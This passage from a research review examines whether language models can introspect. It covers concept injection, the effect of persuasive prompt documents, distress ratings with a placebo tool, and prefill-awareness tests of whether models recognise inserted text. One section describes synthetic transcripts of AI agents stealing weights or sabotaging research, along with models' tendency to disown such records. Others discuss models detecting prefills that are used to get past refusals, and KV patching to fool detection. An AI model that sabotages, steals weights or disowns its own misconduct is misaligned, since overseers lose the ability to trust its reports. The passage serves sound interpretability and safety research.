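With injection at layer 35, the word raised identification from 6.1% to 23.8%. It raised identification more than detection at every layer in both models, though Llama's two gains were close. At layer 40, Llama's detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and its identification from 8.1% to 17.4%.

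Some of the gain in identification comes from the extra detections, because a model has to report a thought before it can name it. But if both of Llama's rates count the same trials, the share of its reports that named the right concept also rose, from about 28% to 48%. So whether a model says "yes" seems to depend mostly on the injection, while the concept it then names seems to depend heavily on the transcript, where its own previous message contains a good candidate.

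The word also changes the model's internal state. Reading "Bread." leaves a representation of bread in the KV cache, and the injection then pushes the model in the same direction. The higher identification rate could partly come from this stronger representation.

Lederman and Mahowald always used the same concept for the prefilled word and the injection, so a model would give the same answer whether it was following the transcript or the injection. Prefilling "Bread." while injecting "oceans" would be more informative. If the model then named bread, it would be following the transcript, and if it named oceans, it would be following the injection.

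### A document arguing that models can introspect

A longer text had a much larger effect in *Latent Introspection*. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, a message about injected thoughts and a reply they had written for it, a pair of curly brackets. They injected a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed both messages and removed it afterward. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, prefilled its answer with "The answer is", and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

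Some versions of the first message included a document arguing that models can introspect. It explained how stored keys and values make earlier activations available to later computation and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The results below are averages over nine concepts and ten sets of vectors.

| Probability of "yes" | No document | Document |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0.2% | 0.8% |
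| Injection | 0.3% | 39.9% |

Injection raised the probability by 0.1 percentage points without the document and by 39.1 percentage points with it. A researcher who tested only without the document would have concluded that injection made no difference.

The document may have brought out a real ability, or it may have made the model more willing to say "yes". A uniform increase in willingness can't explain the results in the table. Without the document, injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by about 0.4. If the document had only added a constant to the log-odds on every trial, injection would have raised the probability with the document from 0.8% to about 1.2%, but the observed figure was 39.9%. The conversion is approximate because the figures are averages, but this can't account for such a large gap.

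Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried other documents: meaningless Latin filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful piece about gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology. When given with the same account of the injection, none of these raised balanced accuracy above 57%, while the document about AI introspection raised it to 70%. So the gain in this model didn't come just from a longer prompt, a positive tone or the topic of introspection.

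The results for larger models fit the willingness explanation better. The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false positive rate rose to 97%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so with the document, the model said "yes" less often when there was an injection than when there wasn't. In Qwen2.5 72B, the document raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but other documents worked about as well, so its argument probably didn't cause the improvement.

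The wording of the question mattered too. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter model only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, its balanced accuracy ranged from 68% to 84% and was highest with the Latin filler. An injected concept may well be salient, so the model could answer correctly without detecting any tampering. When the prompt falsely said that researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, the results were similar to those with the true explanation, so the model apparently couldn't identify what kind of change the researchers had made.

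#### A signal that fades before the answer

Both explanations can be true if the model has the information in either case and the document affects how much of it reaches the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for this information with a logit lens, which converts the vector at an earlier layer into token probabilities as if the vector came from the last layer.

A difference between injected and control trials appeared at about layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection approached 100%. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their two models. Even when a model denied an injection, "yes" was much more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than on control trials.

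This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that removing Gemma's refusal direction increased detection. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't intervene on the late layers, so they can't say what weakens the signal. They suggest that models may learn in later training to deny having unusual abilities, that the initial training text may make claims to have them improbable, or that the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no". A logit lens can also mislead, because earlier layers may not represent "yes" the way the last one does.

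#### Whether the signal has content

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between runs. To score the answers, they used mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the concept that was really there:

$$I = H(\text{choice}) - H(\text{choice} \mid \text{injected concept}),$$

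where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With nine equally likely concepts, $I$ is 0 if the choices are unrelated to the injections and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ if they are always right.

With the true account of the injection, the document raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. An answer worth 1.05 bits is about as useful as narrowing nine concepts down to four. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. Being more willing to say "yes" wouldn't help a model choose the right number, so the increase from the document favours the view that it brings out a real ability.

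The results varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6% of the time when each was the injected concept. But these were also its most common wrong answers, and they made up 43.0% and 32.1% of all its choices. It chose "bread" 0.2% of the time, whether or not bread was the injected concept. These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62, before the late drop, so they measure information inside the model, not the answers it would have given.

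Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the effects of steering persist, which may happen without the model recognising them. For example, a trace of "truth" in the KV cache could draw attention to the line of the list that contains "truth" and make the model more likely to output that line's number, even if it never detected that someone had inserted a thought.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They note that shuffling the numbers rules out a simple bias toward saying the injected word, but claim only that the model can report something specific about the intervention. Across the 24 prompts, detection and mutual information were correlated in the smaller Qwen model (0.68), which might suggest a shared ability, but neither larger model showed a significant correlation. Even in the smaller model, mutual information was highest under a prompt where detection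 was at chance.

They also tried a state that didn't come from a concept vector. A version of the model that had become broadly harmful through fine-tuning processed the first two messages, and the original model then took over and answered the question. The probability of "yes" rose by 0.8 points on average for questions about the intervention, which they don't count as detection, and by 11.9 points for ambiguous control questions, such as whether a calzone is a pizza.

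For the 32-billion-parameter model, the evidence favours the view that the document makes a real trace of the injection affect the answer more, though the model needn't recognise an injected thought for this to happen. Llama's 97% false positive rate shows that the same document can also strongly bias a model towards answering yes. Anyone who adds encouraging text to a prompt therefore needs to rerun the control trials with that text for each model.

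### Misleading text about distress and emotion

Several experiments from 2026 test whether text can change what a model reports about something like an emotion. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a validation system that rejected every submission with a new requirement, so they couldn't complete the task. At every step, the models had to describe their state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

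In some runs, the models could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving "strain". It had no effect on the task. In control runs, they had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. The table shows the average change in the rating between the step where a model used the tool and the next step.

| Change in rating after using the tool | Relief tool | Neutral tool |
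|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The neutral tool is an important control because the models chose when to use a tool. If they used one when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Opus and Gemini used the neutral tool only about ten times each, so their control figures are rough. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools wasn't statistically significant, but its ratings were already low, so they had little room to fall.

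Szeider tried to separate the effect of the tool's description from that of the message it returned, and concluded that the description mattered more. The separation was incomplete because the supposedly neutral message still included a statement that the model's processing state had been reset, and the supposedly neutral description still contained the phrase "a fresh start".

He also told the models to ignore such language and base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the relief tool, and Opus stopped using the tool.

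The task stayed fixed in this experiment, but the models' internal states may have changed. Szeider compares the tool to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really feel less pain, and the description of the tool may likewise have changed the state that the models were rating. His results show that the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going, but they can't show whether the ratings followed the text directly or a state that the text had altered.

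Konrad's *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* comes closer to holding the state fixed. Konrad produced an affect-like state with a constant intervention on the activations and changed the example reports in the prompt. In three open models, examples from the wrong source shifted the reports towards answers typical of that source. Explicitly tying the report to the mechanism in question reduced this shift.

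The wording of the question can have a similar effect. *The Introspection Gap* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards anger or disgust and changed only the question. The model behaved as if it had the emotion but reported none when asked directly, and it reported the emotion when the question was worded differently. This is weak evidence because it comes from a personal blog post about one small model, but it matches the prompt sensitivity in the injection experiments.

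Emotional reports depend on more than the text. Martorell and Bianchi steered their eight models along the probes' directions while leaving the conversation unchanged, and the ratings moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Averaged over models, ratings differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale between steering down and steering up, depending on the state. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of its own happiness may therefore depend on its internal state without being specifically about happiness.

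A probe could help test Szeider's placebo explanation in an open model. The researcher would take a probe reading where the model gives its rating, once after the relief tool and once after a neutral tool with text of the same length. The neutral tool is needed because new text can change the reading even when it has nothing to do with feelings, as the question about response length did in Martorell and Bianchi's study. If the relief tool lowered the ratings but the probe readings after the two tools were the same, the ratings would probably be following the text. If the ratings and readings both fell, the researcher could patch the activation along the probe's direction back to its value after the neutral tool and see whether the ratings recovered.

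## Asking a model whether it wrote its earlier words

Researchers can check a model's answer about whether it wrote something, whereas nobody can say what the correct distress ratings were in Szeider's experiment. If researchers prefill a sentence in a model's turn, they know the model didn't write it, and can then ask the model whether it did. Psychologists have run a similar test on people for two decades.

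### Choice blindness in people

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

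People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed at most 27% of switches. Across all conditions, they noticed at most 26%, including switches they mentioned only in a later interview. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

Most people went on to defend a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found these explanations as confident and detailed as the genuine ones. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so they can't have been remembering their original reasons. Others described the face they had originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

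People may also notice a switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between photographs and each saw the wrong one eight times. They mentioned 56.4% of the switches when explaining their choices. The experimenters then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs, which brought the total to 92.1%. Ten people never mentioned a switch during the experiment but later identified 6.7 of the eight on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on switches they didn't mention at the time.

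This doesn't show that the people in the 2005 experiment also noticed the switch. Grassi and colleagues used no card trick, gave people five seconds to look at the picture, and switched more often, so people had more chances to become suspicious. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants had ruled out a simple fear of speaking up. Researchers still dispute how often people miss the switch, but anyone running such a test should ask participants directly whether they noticed one, because their silence is weak evidence that they didn't.

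People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. A test of authorship therefore also has to measure how often someone disowns a choice that was theirs.

### A benchmark of harmless preferences

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell inserted text from their own earlier output. This ability, called prefill awareness, matters because safety researchers often insert text into a model's turn to see what the model does next, and a model that recognises the insertion may not behave as it would after its own words.

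Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They avoided shocking content because a model that denies writing an inserted sentence about taking over the world may only be judging that it wouldn't say such a thing. They asked each model every question in seven paraphrases and kept a question for that model only if it chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5, and between 346 and 673 for each of the eight models in the main test.

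They inserted text in three places.

| Place | Inserted text | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The start of a chain of thought, cut off mid-sentence | Finishes the reasoning and answers |
| Answer | About the first 25 words of a reply, cut off mid-sentence | Finishes the reply |
| Earlier turn | A complete answer to the question | Responds when the user asks for one final answer |

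Some companies don't let users prefill a model's hidden reasoning. For those companies' models, the researchers put the reasoning in a visible thinking block at the start of the reply.

The inserted text argued either for the option the model preferred or for the other one. In the main test, the same model had written this text earlier, when the researchers told it to argue for a particular option. The text was still off-policy, and the correct answer was "not me", because the model hadn't produced it in the conversation it was now asked about.

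After the model replied, it received a final message explaining that someone might have inserted text into its earlier turns and asking whether that had happened. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning first. In control trials, it got the same question about a transcript with no inserted text.

### How often Claude Opus 4.5 noticed

When the text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 34% of insertions into its reasoning, 35% of insertions into its answer and 9% of inserted earlier turns. It never gave that answer about its own text in the control trials. With no false positives, balanced accuracy is halfway between the detection rate and 100%, so it ranges from about 55% to 68%. Opus missed most insertions but was right whenever it reported one, so the 55% figure doesn't mean it was barely better than guessing, as a balanced accuracy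 that low often does.

Even with zero false positives, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% if the controls covered all 652 questions. But Opus always chose the same option on these questions, so its control replies were probably typical of it. It might disown its own words more often when they were unusual for it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more, including 89% of insertions into its reasoning, but it had a few false positives (4.0% for earlier turns). Gemini 3 Flash denied writing 7.9% of its own replies in the reasoning condition. Four of the other models almost never answered "not me" about any text. Comparisons between models are rough because each model had its own set of questions.

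The wording of the final question made a large difference. Letting Opus reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% (slightly higher than in the main test) to 96%. With the strongest prompt Wang and colleagues tried, Opus detected 95% of these insertions. When they asked only whether Opus had written every word, without mentioning insertion, accuracy fell in every condition.

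One of the more successful prompts listed signs to look for, such as phrasing the model wouldn't use and conclusions it wouldn't reach. This raised balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning to 86%. All those signs are in the visible text, so the prompt may have helped the model read the transcript better without giving it better access to its internal state.

### Disowning the text and drifting away from it

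Models often abandoned the position in the inserted text without saying the text wasn't theirs. In one trial, the inserted answer recommended a weekend in the city. Opus finished the sentence, praised city life for another paragraph, then said it would prefer to go to the countryside. When asked about authorship, it answered "me". Wang and colleagues call this return to the model's usual answer "resistance", and they used GPT-5 to judge whether it had happened.

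In another trial, the inserted turn favoured an open-plan office. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus chose a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." Opus had not given that first answer, but like the people in the choice blindness experiments, it treated the words as its own and gave a motive for them.

Across all models, places and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. The table divides Opus's responses to text that went against its preference into four groups. Wang and colleagues report the figures in the second and third rows. The figures in the other two rows are approximate and were calculated by subtraction from the overall rates.

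| Response of Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning | Answer | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "not me" and returns to its own preference | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Says "me" and returns to its own preference | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Says "not me" and follows the inserted text | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Says "me" and follows the inserted text | 40% | 53% | 63% |

Opus usually went along with an inserted answer, even when it later denied writing it. When the inserted text was an earlier turn, Opus often changed its answer but rarely denied writing that text.

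A correlation near zero across models and conditions can hide a relationship within a single model or condition. In the reasoning column, Opus said "not me" in about half of the trials in which it returned to its own preference, but in only about a fifth of the others. The order of the questions may explain part of this difference. Opus answered the authorship question last, when any return to its own preference was already visible in the transcript and could serve as a surface cue for detection. After inserted reasoning that favoured saltwater, for example, it answered "Freshwater" and later cited the contradiction as evidence of tampering. A researcher could remove this cue by asking about authorship in one copy of the conversation and letting the model continue in another.

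Resistance seems to mostly reflect the strength of the model's preference, rather than show that the model noticed something and didn't say so. A model that strongly prefers the countryside may choose it whatever precedes its answer. When Wang and colleagues also included questions that Opus had answered less consistently, resistance rose steeply with consistency, while detection stayed about the same.

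The two measures diverged further on 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. When text was inserted into its reasoning, Opus returned to its own position 86.8% of the time, up from 48.7% on the harmless questions, but its balanced accuracy on authorship fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. It treated the inserted text as a leading question or as its own mistake. After an inserted turn condemned someone for waking a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

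### Style and preference as cues

Wang and colleagues had four other models rewrite the inserted text in their own styles while keeping its arguments. They estimated how much the changes in style and position each affected Opus's answers. The table gives the increase in log-odds.

| Change to the inserted text | Saying "not me" | Returning to its own preference |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites it | 1.56 | 0.07 |
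| It argues against the preference instead of for it | 0.59 | 3.92 |

An increase of 1.56 multiplies the odds by nearly 5, and an increase of 3.92 multiplies them by about 50. Style mainly affected whether Opus disowned the text, and position mainly affected whether Opus followed it.

Opus disowned rewritten text that agreed with its preference more often than unrewritten text that disagreed with its preference, but it resisted the unrewritten text more often. This is a double dissociation. However, both manipulations changed the visible text, so a model that only read the transcript could produce this pattern.

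Other models relied on different cues. Rewriting the text multiplied the odds of "not me" by 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's answers depended more on the text's position, and its odds of "not me" were 3.7 times as high when the text argued against its preference.

The best evidence that Opus relied on style to detect insertions comes from a test that made them more natural. Wang and colleagues had the model imitate five of its own ordinary answers when it wrote the text to be inserted. Opus's detection rates then fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answers and from 9% to 0% for earlier turns. The new text still argued for the option Opus didn't prefer, so it would have conflicted with any memory of preferring the other one. Opus either had no such memory or made little use of it when it answered.

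At the other extreme, the researchers had the inserted text rewritten as pirate talk, in capital letters, or in a cutesy internet dialect full of stutters. Opus disowned about 90% of each. Gemma 3 27B, which almost never detected ordinary insertions, disowned 1% of the text in capitals and 96% of the text in the internet dialect. A model that seems unable to detect insertions may therefore detect them when the style differs more, although extreme styles can also draw a model into role-play.

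Researchers can ask a model which cues it used, but the answer is another self-report. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the reasons Opus gave in 2,322 traces where it had correctly detected an insertion. For inserted answers and earlier turns, Opus most often cited a voice that didn't sound like its own. For inserted reasoning, it cited an odd format in 97% of the traces, mainly the visible thinking block. But the examples of untampered replies in that condition also have a thinking block. If the control trials looked like those examples, Opus couldn't have used the block to tell tampered replies from untampered ones. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave plausible reasons that didn't match the causes of their choices.

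### Misaligned transcripts and missing controls

In another test, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off shortly before a further bad action, let the tested model continue, and then asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88% of the time.

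This figure has no usable false positive rate. A control would need transcripts in which Opus had done such things by itself, which are hard to obtain. Without them, nobody knows whether Opus recognised that the text was inserted or would disown any record of bad behaviour. Its balanced accuracy would be 94% if it disowned none of its own misconduct, but only 50% if it disowned 88% of it. The 0% rate from the preference questions can't substitute for this control, because a model has much less reason to disown liking herbs than committing a theft.

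Claude Opus 4.6's results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, show that this worry is realistic. The model answered "not me" for nearly all transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. If it had been tested only on other models' transcripts, it would have seemed very good at recognising that they weren't its own.

Task success was another misleading cue in the programming transcripts. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported remembering the whole thinking process. A model with this bias will appear to recognise its own transcripts whenever those are the successful ones.

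A third cue was a hidden tag of encoded text that the evaluation software could add to messages written by GPT-5.2 when it reloaded saved conversations. The software's transcript viewer didn't display the tag, so the people running the test couldn't see it, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as its reason for answering "not me", saying that it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in its replies. Removing the tags changed how often it said it had written the messages by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by much less elsewhere. Researchers therefore need to check the raw request that the model received.

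Even without such faults, accuracy depended heavily on the setting. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming transcripts and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Probably the settings offered different cues and the models were sensitive to different ones, since a general memory of authorship should not produce opposite patterns in the two models.

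### Detecting a replaced turn, and mentioning it

Models usually produce different transcripts, which makes it hard to compare how well they recognise their own. To give 14 models the same material, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and made 14 versions of each, 2,772 in all. They kept one assistant turn, the target, unchanged in some versions and replaced it in the rest with text from elsewhere, usually from another model. Each tested model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited the target turn.

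They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When replacements from unrelated conversations were excluded because they are easy to spot, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 0.76 and Opus 4.5 with 0.75. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the replacements as less suspicious than the originals, perhaps because they treated a polished reply as more normal than a short, casual one.

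None of the tested models had written the surrounding turns, so none could have remembered writing the original. Each had to judge whether one turn fitted the others, as any outside reader could. It also made little difference which model had written the replacement. So the 0.80 is best read as a measure of how much a good reader can learn from the text alone, and a model can score high on a test of authorship without access to its past intentions.

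Wang and colleagues also asked the models which sentences of the target turn someone had inserted. The models that were best at detection did badly at this. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o-mini, which had been worse than chance at detection, scored 0.55. In the examples the researchers give, however, every sentence of the turn was a replacement, so a model would score higher by marking sentences indiscriminately than by picking out only the most suspicious one.

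When asked only to continue the same conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement turn discussed LangChain, a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 when asked, but when told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the change. Its behavior resembles that of the people who saw the wrong photograph and assumed it was part of the experiment.

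Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever questioned their earlier words unprompted. In one example, an earlier turn had the assistant boasting about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 objected that these were "not things I would actually say". Opus 4.5 was judging whether the words fit its character, which a model could do without remembering anything about the conversation. Opus 4.6 was the latest Claude model tested, and later ones may be better at noticing insertions or more willing to mention them.

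### Earlier research on recognising one's own text

Before researchers asked models about insertions, they asked them to recognise their own writing. As Asvin G. and Lindsey recount in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models acting as judges could distinguish their own text from text by other models and by people, and that this biased their judgements in favour of their own. Wataoka and colleagues traced most of this favouritism to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Judges preferred text with low perplexity, whoever had written it, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

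In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity poorly predicted Llama 3 8B's answers when it was asked whether it had written a text. They also identified a direction in its residual stream that they could use to push its answer either way. So a model's preference for its own text and its explicit claims about authorship may have different causes.

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured recognition without asking the models any questions. They had five models read answers that each of the five had written to the same 20 prompts, and recorded the entropy, or uncertainty, of each model's predictions. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was no more certain when reading Llama's answers. The effect was also absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and was largest in those with about 70 billion.

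These studies test whether a given model wrote a text, whereas the prefill tests check whether the model wrote it in this conversation. The correct answers differ when a researcher inserts text that the model wrote elsewhere, as in the main preference test. In that test, a model that recognised its own writing perfectly but had no other information would answer "me" every time and miss every insertion. Opus detected some insertions, which shows that its instructed arguments didn't read like its ordinary answers. This fits the drop in detection after it had its own answers to imitate.

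### Why behaviour alone cannot separate memory from recognition

Suppose Opus answers "not me" when asked whether it wrote a paragraph that praises blockbuster games. It may be comparing the paragraph with a stored intention to choose indie games, or it may be inferring from the transcript that the paragraph doesn't sound like something it would write.

Most of the results could be explained by either a memory of Opus's earlier internal state or a fresh judgement of the text. A paragraph for the wrong option conflicts with both a stored intention and a fresh judgement of what Opus would write. An unfamiliar style is improbable under Opus's predictions at the time, and it looks just as odd afterwards. A hint about what to look for could help Opus either recall its earlier state or judge the text. The imitation test is evidence against a memory of the preferred option, but not against a memory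 of the expected wording, because a good imitation would match that too.

Comparing Opus with an outside observer would be less informative here than in other tests. A second model could read samples of Opus's writing and then judge the same transcripts. If Opus did better, that could be because it has access to its earlier intentions, or just because it is better at recognizing its own style.

A sentence that Opus wrote and the same sentence prefilled in an identical conversation produce the same activations, so keeping the text the same doesn't solve the problem either. Opus is equally likely to say "me" in both cases, although it would be right in only one. If the researcher instead changes the user's question to give Opus a different intention, Opus can read the new question when it judges whether it wrote the sentence. The researcher needs two runs with the same words but different stored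 intentions, which requires altering the model's internal record directly.

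## Editing the record of what the model intended to say

A model asked whether it meant to say a prefilled "bread" could reread the conversation and work out what it would have said, or it could check what it had prepared to say before the word appeared. In ordinary use, the two methods give the same answer, because the model prepares its reply from the same text it would reread.

A researcher can make the model's internal state disagree with the text by changing the activations over the earlier text without changing the words. If the model's report depends only on the words, it should still deny that the model meant to say "bread", but if it depends on the model's earlier preparation, it should accept the word as intended when the altered activations represent it.

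### Making Claude claim a word it didn't choose

Lindsey ran this test on Claude models. He first asked the model what word it thought about when it read a sentence, and told it to answer immediately. He prefilled a random concept word as the reply, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation and injected the prefilled word's concept vector only over the tokens of the sentence, not over the prefilled word, the question or the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.1 now said that it had meant the word. The vector is a reasonable stand-in for an intention, because he had recorded it at the point where the model was about to talk about the concept.

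In Anthropic's account of the "bread" example, Opus also gave a reason, saying it had been thinking about a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. Lindsey had injected only a single concept, and nothing in the conversation mentioned a story. The model soon backed away from this explanation. In his other example, the invented reason was more plausible and the model stuck to it. The model's verdict on whether it had meant to say the word depended on the altered state, but the reason seems to have been made up to fit the verdict, as when people in the choice blindness experiments defended choosing a photograph they had rejected.

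To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, injecting at strengths from 1 to 16 and at layers throughout the model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word, and Lindsey calls the share of replies that did so the "apology rate". He didn't count a reply as an apology if it claimed the word and then backed away, as in the "bread" example. In Opus 4.1, the apology rate fell significantly when the injection was within a particular range of layers, with the largest drop slightly past the middle of the model.

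### What the controls rule out

An injection might make a model more agreeable or more confused regardless of the concept, so Lindsey also injected the vector for a random word other than the prefilled one. When he compared models, he measured each model's drop in apologies from the lower of its two rates with no injection and with the random word. Opus 4 and 4.1 still showed the largest drops.

The model might also defend "bread" just because it is representing bread when it answers. To test this, Lindsey moved the injection to the question after the prefill. This didn't produce a similar effect, so the effect depended on the concept being present before the word.

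A third possibility is that the injection overwrote the model's record of the sentence. If Opus had lost the information that the line was about a painting, "bread" wouldn't have seemed out of place. Lindsey checked how well the model could copy the sentence under the same injection. He had already found that Opus 4.1 could do this at intermediate strengths.

The evidence is weaker for the other models, though many showed some drop in apologies. Lindsey reports each model's largest drop across all layers and strengths, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually above zero even when there is no real effect. Suppose a model's true apology rate were 90% in every condition. With 50 trials per condition, the difference between two rates would vary by about 6 percentage points by chance, and the largest of several dozen such differences could easily exceed 10. Chance is a poor explanation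 for the drop in Opus 4.1, because the effect was concentrated in neighbouring layers.

In Lindsey's experiments on detecting and naming injected concepts, Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the model. Injecting at that layer wasn't effective in the prefill experiment, although one of the other experiments used the same opening message and injected over the same tokens. At that layer, an injection of "bread" could lead Opus to answer "bread" when it was free to reply, but did little to make it accept a prefilled "bread" as its own. If the model judged whether the word was its own by simply rerunning its answer from the altered activations, that layer should have worked for both. Lindsey takes the difference as a sign that the model uses separate mechanisms to report its thoughts and to check them against its output.

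He suggests that attention could do the checking. A transformer decides how strongly position $t$ attends to an earlier position $s$ by comparing a query vector from $t$ with the key stored at $s$:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of each vector. In what Lindsey calls a concordance head, the query would represent the word in the model's turn and the key would represent what the model had been preparing to say. The score would be high if both represented bread and low if one represented bread and the other paintings. This is speculation, and he hasn't located such heads in Claude. He does point out that the mechanism could help models notice prefills meant to get past their refusals.

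The activations over the sentence contain the model's interpretation of it as well as any plan for a reply. An injection could add bread to that interpretation, making "bread" seem like a sensible answer even if the model never consulted a plan. The result is therefore evidence against the model judging from the raw words alone, but the model could still be judging from an altered reading of them.

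The injection also affects how the model processes the prefilled word "bread", because the model attends to the altered sentence as it does so. The word may therefore register as less surprising, and the model could later use that weaker surprise instead of its plan. To rule this out, a researcher has to leave the activations over the prefilled text unchanged and edit the earlier record only after the model has processed that text.

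### Replacing the stored record of a prompt

Asvin G. and Lindsey edited this record in Llama 3.1 70B with KV patching, which replaces the stored keys and values for some tokens with those computed from another prompt. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open and the other named it, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Other pairs covered hockey, mercury, Socrates and the telephone. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the keys and values from one could replace those from the other position by position.

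A system prompt told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. Llama had to answer the user, examine its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the patch in two directions, shown in the table.

| | Inducing a false detection | Suppressing a true detection |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Think of a food | Think of a food |
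| Start of the answer | Llama's own choice, such as pizza | Prefilled text about haggis |
| Verdict without the patch | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Source of the patched entries | Describe haggis | Describe haggis |
| Verdict with the patch | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

To induce a false detection, the researchers let Llama choose a food and write about it, then replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the haggis prompt. The transcript still showed a request for any food and an answer about, for example, pizza. But when Llama attended to the user's message, it retrieved the keys and values for haggis, and it misidentified its own answer as prefilled.

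The researchers tried to stop Llama from detecting a real prefill. After the open prompt, they prefilled the opening of an answer about haggis, which Llama normally flagged as not its own. When they put haggis entries in the stored record so that it matched the prefill, Llama accepted the text as its own.

The first manipulation produced a false detection for all eight topics at one or more onsets, the points in the response where the patch began. When the patch began at the first generated token, it worked for only five of the eight. An early patch may also change what Llama writes next, which could remove the mismatch. The researchers tried more than one onset, so there were several chances to get a false detection for each topic. A control patch from another open prompt about food, tried at the same onsets, would show how often the verdict changes without a change of topic.

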